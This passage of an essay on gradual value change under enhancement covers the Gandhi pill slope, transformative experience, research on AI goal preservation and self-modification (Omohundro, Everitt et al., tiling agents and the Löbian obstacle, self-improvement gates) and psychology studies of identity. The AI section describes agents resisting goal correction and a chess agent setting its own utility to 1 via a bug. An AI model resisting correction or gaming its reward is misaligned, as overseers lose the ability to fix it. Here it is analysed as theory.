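| 100 | −900 | – | – |

Each pill looks like a gain of $900,000 to Gandhi when he is about to take it, so he agrees in small steps to a change he would have refused as a whole. The original Gandhi would have turned down an offer of $100 million to take all hundred pills at once, just as he turned down the murder pill.

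Taking the pills more slowly doesn't help. At one pill a year he has plenty of time to think, but he thinks with the values he has left, and the results in the table don't change. He can approve of every step and still lose his values, like the doctor who lost interest in poor patients.

Alexander proposes that Gandhi commit himself before he starts. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. At the invented prices, the 95% Gandhi expects to gain 2.5 million from another five pills, so the threat deters him only if he values the possessions at more than that. The oath works only if he still cares about oaths. A friend who takes no pills is a more reliable guard, and has an advantage over the wife of Parfit's Russian, who aged along with the man she was supposed to restrain.

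If Gandhi foresees the slide and cannot commit himself to stopping, he should refuse even the first pill, because his choice is between nothing and a loss of 900 million. If he can commit himself, he can take five pills and stop. But the 95% Gandhi will want to draw a new line at 90%, with the same argument the original Gandhi had for 95%, so the commitment has to bind a later Gandhi who sincerely disagrees with it.

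It also helps if the line is in an obvious place. Alexander calls such a line a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same obvious choice without discussing it. Alexander's example is a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. Ten more minutes always seem harmless, but if he plays past midnight, there is no other natural place to stop before sunrise. Ruth might likewise find it easier to stop for a long review at the top of the present human range than at 27 items.

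Slopes can also form without any change in values. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* discusses "cost-lowering" slopes, where taking one step makes the next cheaper. A city that has paid for street cameras to catch speeding drivers can use them to track everybody for very little extra money. If Ruth's first operation leaves a socket in her skull, every later enhancement will be cheaper, and she may go further than she planned even if her values stay the same.

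Commitments can protect bad values as well as good ones. If somebody paid a bigot to take pills that each made him 1% less prejudiced, he could also commit to stopping at 95% of his original prejudice. A friend who enforced that commitment would be helping to keep him a bigot. The values he approved of at the start don't automatically deserve more respect than those he would have approved of at the end.

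### Choosing an experience that changes the chooser

Gandhi knows roughly what violent people are like, but Ruth has no idea what it is like to hold forty things in mind. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that the usual method of deciding rationally, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, does not work for choices like Ruth's.

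Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, so they can't say beforehand how good the experience would be for them. Some also change what people care about. Paul's examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. If an experience does both, a person deciding whether to have it can't assign it a value, and it is unclear whether their present or future preferences should determine that value. Even if all the vampires say they are delighted, their answers may reflect preferences they acquired by becoming vampires.

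Suppose a protective AI could supply the missing number by telling Ruth how she would rate each life out of 100. She now gives her ordinary life 60 and the enhanced life 40, but after the enhancement she would give the enhanced life 90 and prefer it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the ratings of a person's different selves. If Ruth's present and future selves count equally, the enhanced life gets 65 and the ordinary one still gets 60, so she should go ahead. If her present self gets more than 60% of the weight, she should decline.

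It is hard to say what the weights should be. Gandhi at the bottom of his slope might rate his murderous life very highly, but few people would want that rating to count in its favour.

Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. This gives a curious person a reason to accept an enhancement. But she would have the same reason to join a cult, so it does little to help her choose between changes.

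Small steps do help with the missing number. Ruth can make a fair guess at what life would be like with 4.4 items instead of four, so the yearly plan could replace one choice she can't assess with 24 that she can. But it also puts her in Gandhi's position, because changes small enough for her to judge may also be small enough that she keeps accepting them until her values have changed a great deal.

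Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a way to distinguish learning a new value from sliding into one. Someone who finds classical music dull might take a course in it because she suspects she is missing something. She can't fully explain why she goes, since the best reason is the value of the music, which she doesn't yet appreciate. Callard calls such a reason "proleptic". The student acts on a faint grasp of the value, knows her grasp is poor, and tries to improve it. Callard thinks people usually become parents or music lovers this way, over a long time, rather than through a single decision made before they have the new values.

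Gandhi, the doctor and the boy who took up the trumpet all changed gradually and approved of each step. The boy differs from the other two in why his values changed. He came to love jazz by listening to it. Gandhi takes the pills for the money, without trying to learn anything or ever suspecting that he has failed to appreciate murder, and the doctor took the clinic job to clear her debts.

On Callard's account, a person needs time to practise and make mistakes. An overnight jump would skip most of that, though Ruth could do some of it in advance. She might spend years working on paper through problems that involve keeping track of forty items at once, until she had some idea of what a larger memory was good for.

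Callard explains how a person can reason her way towards new values, but such reasoning doesn't guarantee that the values are good. A recruit to a cult may also begin with a faint sense of its value and work hard to see more.

### Why a goal-directed machine would protect its goal

Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill has a close parallel in AI theory. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that nearly any advanced AI would refuse a change of goal, whatever its goal was. He expects such systems to protect their utility functions, the rules they use to score how good an outcome is.

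Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and someone offers to make it want staples. It judges the offer as it judges everything else, by predicting how many paperclips will result. A future self that wants staples will make few paperclips, so the AI declines, and it doesn't have to fear change or be fond of its goal to do so. Omohundro uses the word "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract it.

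An agent can sometimes serve its current goals better by changing them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that is ordered to care about ecosystems instead. It works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds that an AI might gain by changing its goals to resist blackmail, because threats against things it doesn't value give a blackmailer no leverage.

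These changes are not value drift, because the earlier self endorsed them. But after the order about ecosystems, the machine no longer values paperclips at all. Advance endorsement ensures that a mind had a reason to give up the values it lost, but not that any of its values survive.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to pursue a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

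This is right about Gandhi after he takes the pill, when he makes no error of reasoning in killing people. But when he decides to take it, he still wants peace and can foresee what will happen. If he cares about the future, taking the pill is a mistake. The argument works better for an agent that cares only about the present moment.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test Omohundro's idea on agents whose basic desires are picked at random. He found some bias towards keeping those desires. The bias is much weaker than a law, but it suggests that the paperclip example isn't a special case.

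### Three ways to value the future

An AI will protect its goal only if it evaluates its own future in a particular way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent could evaluate its future. At each step, the agent acts in the world and can also choose its next utility function.

In the formulas below, *u*ₜ is the agent's utility function at the present step *t*. It gives a score between 0 and 1 to *h*ₖ, the history of the world up to step *k*. The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later scores count for less. E-same is the expected value the agent calculates if it assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, however it changes itself. E-real is the expected value it calculates when it accounts for how its changed self will choose. Each sum runs from the present step to infinity.

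| Agent | Value it gives to an action |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E-same of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ) |
| Ignorant | E-same of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ) |
| Realistic | E-real of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ) |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful play scores 0.5 per step, careless play scores 0.05, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, playing carefully forever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

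The hedonistic agent scores each future by the goal it will have at the time. If it types the command, every future scores 1, for a total of 10, so it types the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that no other policy can score higher by this agent's formula. In the worst case, the agent's only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps getting the perfect score.

The ignorant agent uses its present goal but doesn't realise that a new goal will change how it plays. It expects a total of 5 whether or not it types the command, so it is indifferent and might wreck itself by accident.

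The realistic agent also uses its present goal, and it predicts that its changed self would play carelessly. Typing the command would therefore be worth 0.95 (0.5 for the current move and 0.45 for all the later ones), while leaving its goal alone would be worth 5, so it doesn't type the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will change only into versions of itself that choose equally well by the original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. They describe the good performance of such agents as "nearly tautological", since the formula already measures success by the original goal. The comparison shows that an agent needs both foresight and its present standards to keep its goal.

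People can resemble any of these agents. Someone who would take a drug to be content with whatever happens is hedonistic. A patient whose new medicine makes gambling more attractive, and who expects to manage his savings as before, is ignorant. Gandhi is realistic when he refuses the murder pill. If he were also realistic about the small pills, he would consider the later ones when deciding whether to take the first, and would refuse it unless he had a way to stop at five.

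This result does not depend on the pace of change. A realistic agent keeps its goal whether it rewrites itself every hour or once a century, because it knows the consequences of each change in advance. Going slowly helps only an agent that learns some of the consequences after the change.

Keeping the goal can also be a serious drawback. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist correction. If they intend to update its utility function as it learns about values, it will want to stop learning because its later values would serve its present ones badly, and a realistic child would refuse to grow up for the same reason.

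### Trusting a successor's proofs

A realistic agent has to predict how its successor will choose. This is difficult if the successor is cleverer, since anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play just as well. The agent therefore needs general grounds for trusting its successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that seek these grounds in mathematical proof, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A type of agent "tiles" if each one approves a successor like itself, so that the type repeats like identical tiles on a floor. A related term is "reflective stability": a feature of a mind, such as its goal, has this property if the mind would choose to keep it when considering whether to change it.

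Suppose Agent One acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering building Agent Two, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same system. Agent Two will therefore do only what T proves to be safe, but Agent One can't conclude from this that Agent Two's actions will all be safe, because it can't establish that whatever T proves to be safe is safe.

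The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system T that can do a reasonable amount of arithmetic. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. In other words, T can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

The proof uses a sentence L built to be equivalent to □L → P, or "if T can prove L, then P". It assumes that T proves □P → P. The following argument can then be carried out inside T. If L has a proof, then □L → P has a proof. The sentence □L has one too, because T can verify any proof of L. Together these give a proof of P, so P is true by the assumption. This establishes □L → P, which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves both L and □L, which together imply P.

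To trust Agent Two completely, Agent One would have to prove the middle claim for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. Agent One could instead check each of Agent Two's actions itself, but then there would be little point in building Agent Two. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

One partial solution is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can trust only a successor whose system is weaker still. This is a poor model for enhancement, because an agent that began 24 levels above T₀ could modify itself only 24 times before it reached T₀, and each change would leave it able to prove less.

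Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out of levels. One leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, so that every agent in the chain can use the same system. They thought these methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) removes the contradiction by describing agents who do not always know what they know. Such an agent can have a proof of L without having a proof that L has a proof, so one step of Löb's argument fails and the theorem no longer follows. Like sensible people, these agents are confident in particular beliefs for which they have good evidence, but not in everything they believe. They still need some evidence that their successors are safe.

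In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probability, for which Löb's theorem does not hold. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before they learned their situation.

The theory's standard example has a perfect predictor toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An updateless agent pays after heads, even though paying then looks like a pure loss, because a policy of paying is worth $45 on average.

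An agent like this has less need for a friend to hold its possessions, because it already does what it would have committed to doing. An updateless Gandhi would stop at five pills on his own if he kept judging by his original values. But the pills change those values, and perhaps also his adherence to the decision theory.

Demski and colleagues prove that their agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves if rewards depend on what agents do and not on how they think. This proof assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Their more realistic result, for an agent that makes one choice at a time, needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change only a single later response, and the agent must know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you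 have found it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last assumption. If an agent misjudges the value of its later choices, it can overrate a modification by the same amount, but the error does not grow through the proof. For the agent to trust itself fully, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. This gives a modest reason to pause between enhancements, because a newly enlarged mind has little experience of its own choices and its estimates are likely to be worst just after a change.

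### Updates that pass every test

Ruth plans to try each change for a month and keep it if it seems good, without formally proving anything about herself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) analyses the software equivalent, an automatic gate that tests each proposed update and must accept or reject it in a finite time.

No gate that screens a program's updates can accept every improvement and nothing else if it has to work for all possible programs. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code doesn't remove this limit. A gate that requires a proof of improvement can avoid accepting any bad update, but it will reject infinitely many good ones.

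Time limits make the problem easier. If the gate runs each program for a fixed time and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can reliably find one that improves the test score. But the score may not measure what matters. Suppose a program can do 20 tasks correctly, but so slowly that it finishes none before the test ends and scores 0. An update makes one task fast and breaks another, so the score rises to 1 while the number of tasks the program can do with enough time falls to 19. After ten such updates, the score is 10, but the program can do only 10 of the original 20 tasks. Every update passed the test, and none was designed to fool the gate.

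A month's trial can also miss slower changes. Each step might, for example, give Ruth a quicker wit, which she would notice within a month, but reduce her patience to look after a friend through a long illness, which would take years to show. She could be pleased with all 24 trials even if each step made her a worse friend.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much larger time budget. For Ruth, this might mean stopping for several years after every few steps. This is one of the better arguments for a slow pace in calendar time, because thinking faster would not shorten her friend's illness. It is an open question how quickly losses could build up if the updates adapted to the schedule of checks.

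The impossibility proofs cover only fully automatic gates, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a human, though that person could still be wrong.

### People without a written goal

The realistic agent can compare its present utility function with a proposed one because both are written down. Ruth has no such record of her wants, which conflict, vary with her mood, and in some cases form only when she has to choose. Judging the future by her present goals is good advice where those goals are clear, but where they aren't, she may have no settled preference to preserve.

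She also lacks the agent's knowledge of what each change will do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a self-improving AI system would need more than a complete description of its own structure to predict the effects of changes to itself. It would also need a model of how it processes information, where it goes wrong, and how it responds to being modified. By the same reasoning, a perfect scan of Ruth's brain would not be enough for her to predict what a change would do.

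But people don't need proofs to trust themselves. Ruth can reasonably expect to be as careful with money next year as she is now, though she could never prove it. Whether such confidence is enough depends partly on how many changes she makes. To have a 99% chance of getting through 24 changes without a disaster, she can accept a risk of about 1 in 2,400 per change. An emulated mind that made a billion changes would need to keep the risk of each below about 1 in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how ordinary judgement could justify that much confidence. The Löbian obstacle might therefore be a practical problem for a mind that constantly rewrites itself, though it is a remote one for Ruth.

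These models assume that keeping one's goals is always a success, and of their assumptions this one fits people worst. Fred wants to lose his hatred, and the smoker wants to lose his craving. Reflective stability doesn't depend on whether a goal is good, so the murderous Gandhi might have it too. Everitt and colleagues point out that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

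One possible fix is to make the wish to improve part of the goal. An agent could have the fixed aim of pursuing whatever is really worthwhile, and treat its particular values as its best guesses so far about what that is. It would then have no reason to stop learning, because new evidence would change its guesses but not its aim. Callard's music student is in a similar position, since she already expects her later taste to be better than her present one.

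But this works only if something in the mind stays fixed. Ruth's idea of what counts as an improvement is also something she has learned, and a much larger mind might revise it along with everything else. She would find it hard to protect that idea with a commitment, because she would first have to say exactly what it was. She could more easily protect a few things she can describe and is sure about, such as never being cruel to her children, and leave the rest free to change.

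## Experiments and long-term surveys on how people change

Ruth has no written list of her values, and if someone asked her which parts of herself mattered most, she might answer wrongly. Psychologists have asked thousands of people similar questions about imaginary patients and about their own futures. Other researchers have given the same questionnaires to the same adults for decades, which shows how much people change without enhancement.

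### Which changes seem to alter a person most

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report five online experiments with Americans. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has a car accident in 2049 and receives replacement brain tissue. Each participant read one of five endings and rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories, 3.7 when he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

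In another experiment, 209 people considered pills that each removed a single trait, and rated from 0 to 100% how much each pill would change the person who took it. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would have altered the friend's "true self".

| Kind of trait | Average rating, pill | Average rating, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
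| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memories | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Basic cognition | – | 38.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Basic cognition includes attention and planning, so it is the closest category to Ruth's working memory. A friend who had become better at multitasking scored only 32. In a reincarnation experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive into the next life. They chose honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, and being smart in only 38%.

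Most people would therefore probably say that Ruth was still Ruth if her memory grew and nothing else about her changed. But participants in the pill experiment were told to assume that nothing else would change, and Yudkowsky's argument about brain design gives reasons to doubt that memory can grow without other changes.

The main finding seems solid. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication, and Heiphetz (2018) found that children aged eight to ten also think people change more when they lose widely shared moral beliefs.

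Researchers disagree about the explanation. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people keep track of each other mainly as possible friends and partners, so they care most about traits that affect relationships. In their pill experiment, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for losing the ability to recognise celebrities. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) argue that a trait matters more if people believe many of their other traits depend on it. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose found in three studies that judgements of identity depend directly on whether someone keeps their purpose, but not directly on morality.

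What to watch during an enhancement depends on which of these explanations is right. If Chen and colleagues are right, Ruth might feel that a larger working memory had changed her a great deal once she noticed how many of her habits had depended on her old one.

A high rating for how much losing a trait alters a person does not mean that the trait is worth keeping. In the pill experiment, losing psychopathy scored 74, while losing empathy scored 64. A protective AI that slowed the changes that alter people most would delay a psychopath's cure longer than a kind man's loss of empathy.

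### Changes for the better

Phineas Gage was an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. According to the usual story, he became so unpleasant that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether people would react the same way if the accident had improved him.

Some of the 140 participants read about a kind man named Phineas who became cruel, and the rest read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They answered on a scale from 1 (he was the same person with some changes) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards thinking that Phineas had survived in either case.

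This seems to conflict with the high score for losing psychopathy, which is surely an improvement. But Strohminger and Nichols asked how much someone would change, whereas Tobia asked whether the original person still existed, and a person can change enormously and still exist. Urminsky and Bartels argue that people also have a third idea in mind, personal continuity, which they distinguish from both strict identity and mere similarity.

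Tobia ran a similar experiment with Parfit's young Russian, who plans to give his land to the peasants and tries to stop his later self from keeping it. In the reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land and fears that he will become a socialist. Another 140 people used the same scale, and their average rating was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one. Readers' sympathy for the wife who refuses to release her husband may therefore come partly from liking his youthful politics. Tobia's later paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, suggests that the direction of a change also affects ethical judgements.

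What counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) used a sample of 803 Americans to repeat two earlier experiments. Participants tended to think that a change for the better revealed someone's true self, and liberals and conservatives tended to see the true self in changes towards their own views. The effect of politics was much larger than in the original experiment, at 0.35 compared with 0.04 on a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1.

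This is a problem for the idea of giving a say to people who knew Ruth before her enhancement. If her brother disliked her new opinions, he might sincerely report that the real Ruth was gone. He would still be a useful witness to particular facts, such as whether she had stopped visiting their mother.

Undoing an enhancement may also feel worse than undergoing it. Tobia discusses Charlie Gordon, the man in Daniel Keyes's novel whose surgery makes him brilliant for a while. Readers can easily see the brilliant Charlie as the same man, but his later decline seems like a death, even though he ends up much as he began. This is only an interpretation of a novel, but if people generally react this way, Ruth's family might accept each of her annual steps and be horrified by a proposal to reverse them.

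### Expecting and wanting to change

People may judge their own changes differently from those of a man in a story. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 people to imagine 40 of their own characteristics changing and to rate each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). The average was 27 for people who imagined improving and 50 for those who imagined getting worse. A third group, which wasn't told the direction of the change, averaged 44. In that group, changes to morality again scored highest, at 63, and changes to memories scored lowest, at 26.

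In a second study, 299 people chose traits that they expected to improve, stay the same or get worse. They then imagined each of the three outcomes.

| Imagined outcome | Expected to improve | Expected to stay the same | Expected to get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 19 | 26 | 43 |
| Stays the same | 34 | 18 | 33 |
| Gets worse | 69 | 72 | 39 |

The last column is the most relevant to enhancement. When people expected a trait to get worse, they thought an improvement would make them feel about as unlike themselves as the decline would. People expected most of the memories they chose to get worse. A treatment that reversed the mental effects of ageing would therefore contradict what many people expect for themselves, and some might find it alienating even if they were glad to have it. A slower pace would give them time to revise their expectations, though a good explanation beforehand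 might do the same.

Going without an enhancement could also make people feel less like themselves. Another 310 people considered a trait they wanted to improve. The average rating was 15 if the trait improved and 33 if it stayed the same. Two further studies, with 399 and 361 people, found similar patterns after allowing for how good people thought their traits already were. If Ruth has long thought of herself as someone who will become cleverer, a ban might disturb her more than the enhancement would.

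None of the participants were imagining anything like Ruth's tenfold gain. Someone who imagines becoming more intelligent probably thinks of being a bit quicker at work, so these numbers are weak evidence about changes beyond the human range.

### What people would take a pill for

People would mostly choose to enhance the traits they consider least important to who they are. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, reported four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their minds. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to the self. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives their ranking of the traits, with reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness lowest, concentration near the middle, and empathy and kindness at the top. The concern people mentioned most often was authenticity.

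Ruth's wish for a bigger working memory would therefore be fairly typical. But if everyone chose as these participants did, people would become much cleverer while staying about as kind and self-controlled. This resembles Benson-Tilsen's worry about a three-year-old with an adult's strength. A speed limit would slow the growing imbalance but not correct it.

The reluctance was also easy to overcome. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than as enhancing them, they became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. A superintelligence could presumably be more persuasive than the slogan. If it wanted Ruth's consent to be meaningful, it would have to describe the choice carefully, since a description that made her comfortable could also make her agree to almost anything.

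### How much values change in adult life

Ordinary adults provide a rough baseline for how much values change without enhancement. Most long-term studies of values use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges them in four groups:

- **Self-transcendence** covers helping others and protecting nature.
- **Self-enhancement** covers success and power.
- **Conservation** covers order, politeness and tradition.
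- **Openness to change** covers pleasure, daring and creativity.

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that all four groups of values changed up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in childhood and adolescence. Many researchers had assumed that values settle by early adulthood. The study used two German panels, one that followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists for 18 years and another that covered 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. As people got older, self-transcendence and conservation became more important to them, and self-enhancement became less so.

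The two panels used different questionnaires. The general-population panel measured conservation with questions about having children and a happy relationship. A rise in conservation there might mean only that people in their thirties had started families, so it is hard to say how much their deeper values had changed.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen et al., 2022) followed Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years. Values changed in every generation, and most in the youngest. Kindness to people close to them, concern for everyone, independence and security became more important to this generation, while excitement and power became less important.

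Few other studies have lasted this long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) found only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan approach to adult values, and noted that most of the remaining evidence covers between three months and three years. Comparing people of different ages is quicker but less reliable. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compared people aged 18 to 75 and found more conservation and less openness at older ages. But today's 70-year-olds grew up in a different world from today's 20-year-olds, which may explain part of the difference.

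A population's average values can stay the same while individuals change a lot, for example if half become much more traditional and half much less so. One study that Smallenbroek and colleagues describe measured the values of Australian adults twice, two years apart, and looked at change in individuals. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.58 for self-direction, which changed least, and 0.26 for power, which changed most. Perfect stability would give a correlation of 1. Some of the shortfall is noise, because people fill in questionnaires a little differently from one day to the next, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

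Major events probably change values faster than ageing does. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues found that conservation values became more important to new mothers in Finland. They also followed Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland, some of whose values shifted soon after the move and later moved back towards their starting point. If enhancement works in a similar way, researchers who test people soon after each step could mistake a temporary reaction for a lasting change. War would test values more severely, but the German and Dutch panels followed people living in peacetime, so they provide little evidence about its effects.

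### A baseline from personality

Personality data give a better idea of how much people change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panels with 166,971 people from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rose by 0.48. The importance of religion, the closest thing to a value among the study's 32 main measures, rose by 0.35.

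Wright and colleagues also added up the size of every yearly change, whether up or down, to measure total movement rather than net change. By this measure, conscientiousness moved 1.91 standard deviations and the importance of religion 0.97, the smallest total of all 32. The true totals are probably somewhat lower, because this method also counts random errors as change.

The personality shift of 1.75 standard deviations that might come with Benson-Tilsen's target for intelligence would take about 167 years at the rate average extraversion falls with age. An enhancement that produced it in 24 years would change personality about seven times as fast as ageing does.

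Twenty-four years may still be long enough, since individuals can change much faster than the average and many do so without disaster. But the comparison gives a protective AI a baseline. If Ruth's personality began to change several times faster than other people's, the AI would have a reason to look more closely at what was happening to her values.

### The end of history illusion

People may underestimate how much they will change. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. Quoidbach and his colleagues called this the "end of history illusion".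 In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

The studies have a weakness, which is that they did not record people's predictions and check them ten years later. People might remember more change than occurred, in which case their predictions could be right. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019), for example, British participants remembered their values changing by 1.61 points over the past ten years and expected a change of 1.09 over the next ten. If their values really change by 1.09 points a decade and they remember 48% more change than occurred, they would give these same answers and their predictions would be correct. Chinese participants remembered a change of 1.18 and expected 1.10, a much smaller gap, so the illusion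 may not be universal.

Quoidbach and his colleagues checked their personality results against an American study that had measured its participants twice, about ten years apart. The change people remembered was close to the change measured in that study. The researchers had no similar check for values.

Another possibility is that people know how personality usually changes with age. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), adults aged 18 to 40 said that they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect either trait to change over the next ten. Long-term research has found a similar pattern, with openness rising in youth and then levelling off, so their expectations may have been sensible. Such knowledge would not help Ruth, because nobody has ever grown older with a working memory of forty items.

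Wright and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by asking 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a typical life. Participants rated personality traits as changing less than almost everything else, although the panels showed that they change about as much as things like self-esteem and life satisfaction. Because ratings on the 11-point scale can't be converted into standard deviations, the study shows that people underestimate personality change relative to other changes, but not by how much, or whether they underestimate it in absolute terms. Participants were also rating people in general. Wright and colleagues note that people usually expect others to change more than they will themselves, so their forecasts for their own lives might be worse.

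If the illusion is real, Parfit's Russian was unusual in taking precautions against his later self. Most people would expect to keep their ideals and see no need for a document like his. If a protective AI only offered such safeguards, few people might want them, especially among those about to change most.

### Whether speed matters in itself

None of these studies varied the speed of a change while keeping its amount the same. Strohminger and Nichols asked about both pills and 40 years of ageing, and morality scored about 60 in each case, but the two experiments used different traits and questions. In Tobia's stories, Gage changes in an instant and the Russian over many years. The Russian's change scored slightly higher, but his story also involves a marriage, a promise and a political dispute. Molouki and Bartels let participants imagine whatever period seemed natural. They found a similar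 pattern when they asked 67 more people to imagine changes over one year, but did not compare that year with a single night.

A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Participants could read about a woman whose mind changes over a night, a year or 24 years, with the same starting and final minds in every version. Some versions could say that she welcomed the change. This would also answer Jennifer Rowe's question, in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium*, about whether people would be more willing to accept the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced what had happened to him.

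A test of speed would need more people than Tobia used. If speed had as large an effect as direction did in the Gage story, an experiment with 70 people in each group would detect it only about 57% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 160 people in each group, or 480 across the three speeds.

If people thought the woman was more clearly the same person after a slow change, a protective AI would learn that a slow pace reassures families, which is useful, but not whether a slow pace better preserves her values. The reassurance might even do harm if it made people less likely to notice that her values had changed.

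The doctor who lost interest in poor patients, for example, probably thinks of her change as growing up and becoming realistic. She might give it a low score on the scale that Molouki and Bartels used, just as the boy who came to love jazz would give his change a low score. So a protective AI could not learn which kind of change Ruth had been through by asking her every year whether she still felt like herself.

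## Medical cases of sudden change in personality and values

Doctors can't always learn how a patient has changed by asking him. Parkinson's disease gradually destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger needed for movement, and treatments for it occasionally change what patients want. Some patients feel better than they have in years while running up debts that would once have horrified them.

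These cases are the closest evidence on rapid, physically caused changes to a mind. Unlike people with Williams syndrome, whose brains differ from the start, these patients had settled adult personalities before they changed. But they were all ill, and no treatment made any of them more intelligent.

### A choice between two states of mind

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in a small region of the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. For Parkinson's disease, they often choose the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement but is also linked to circuits for emotion and motivation. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off from outside the body, and most of its effects fade once it is off.

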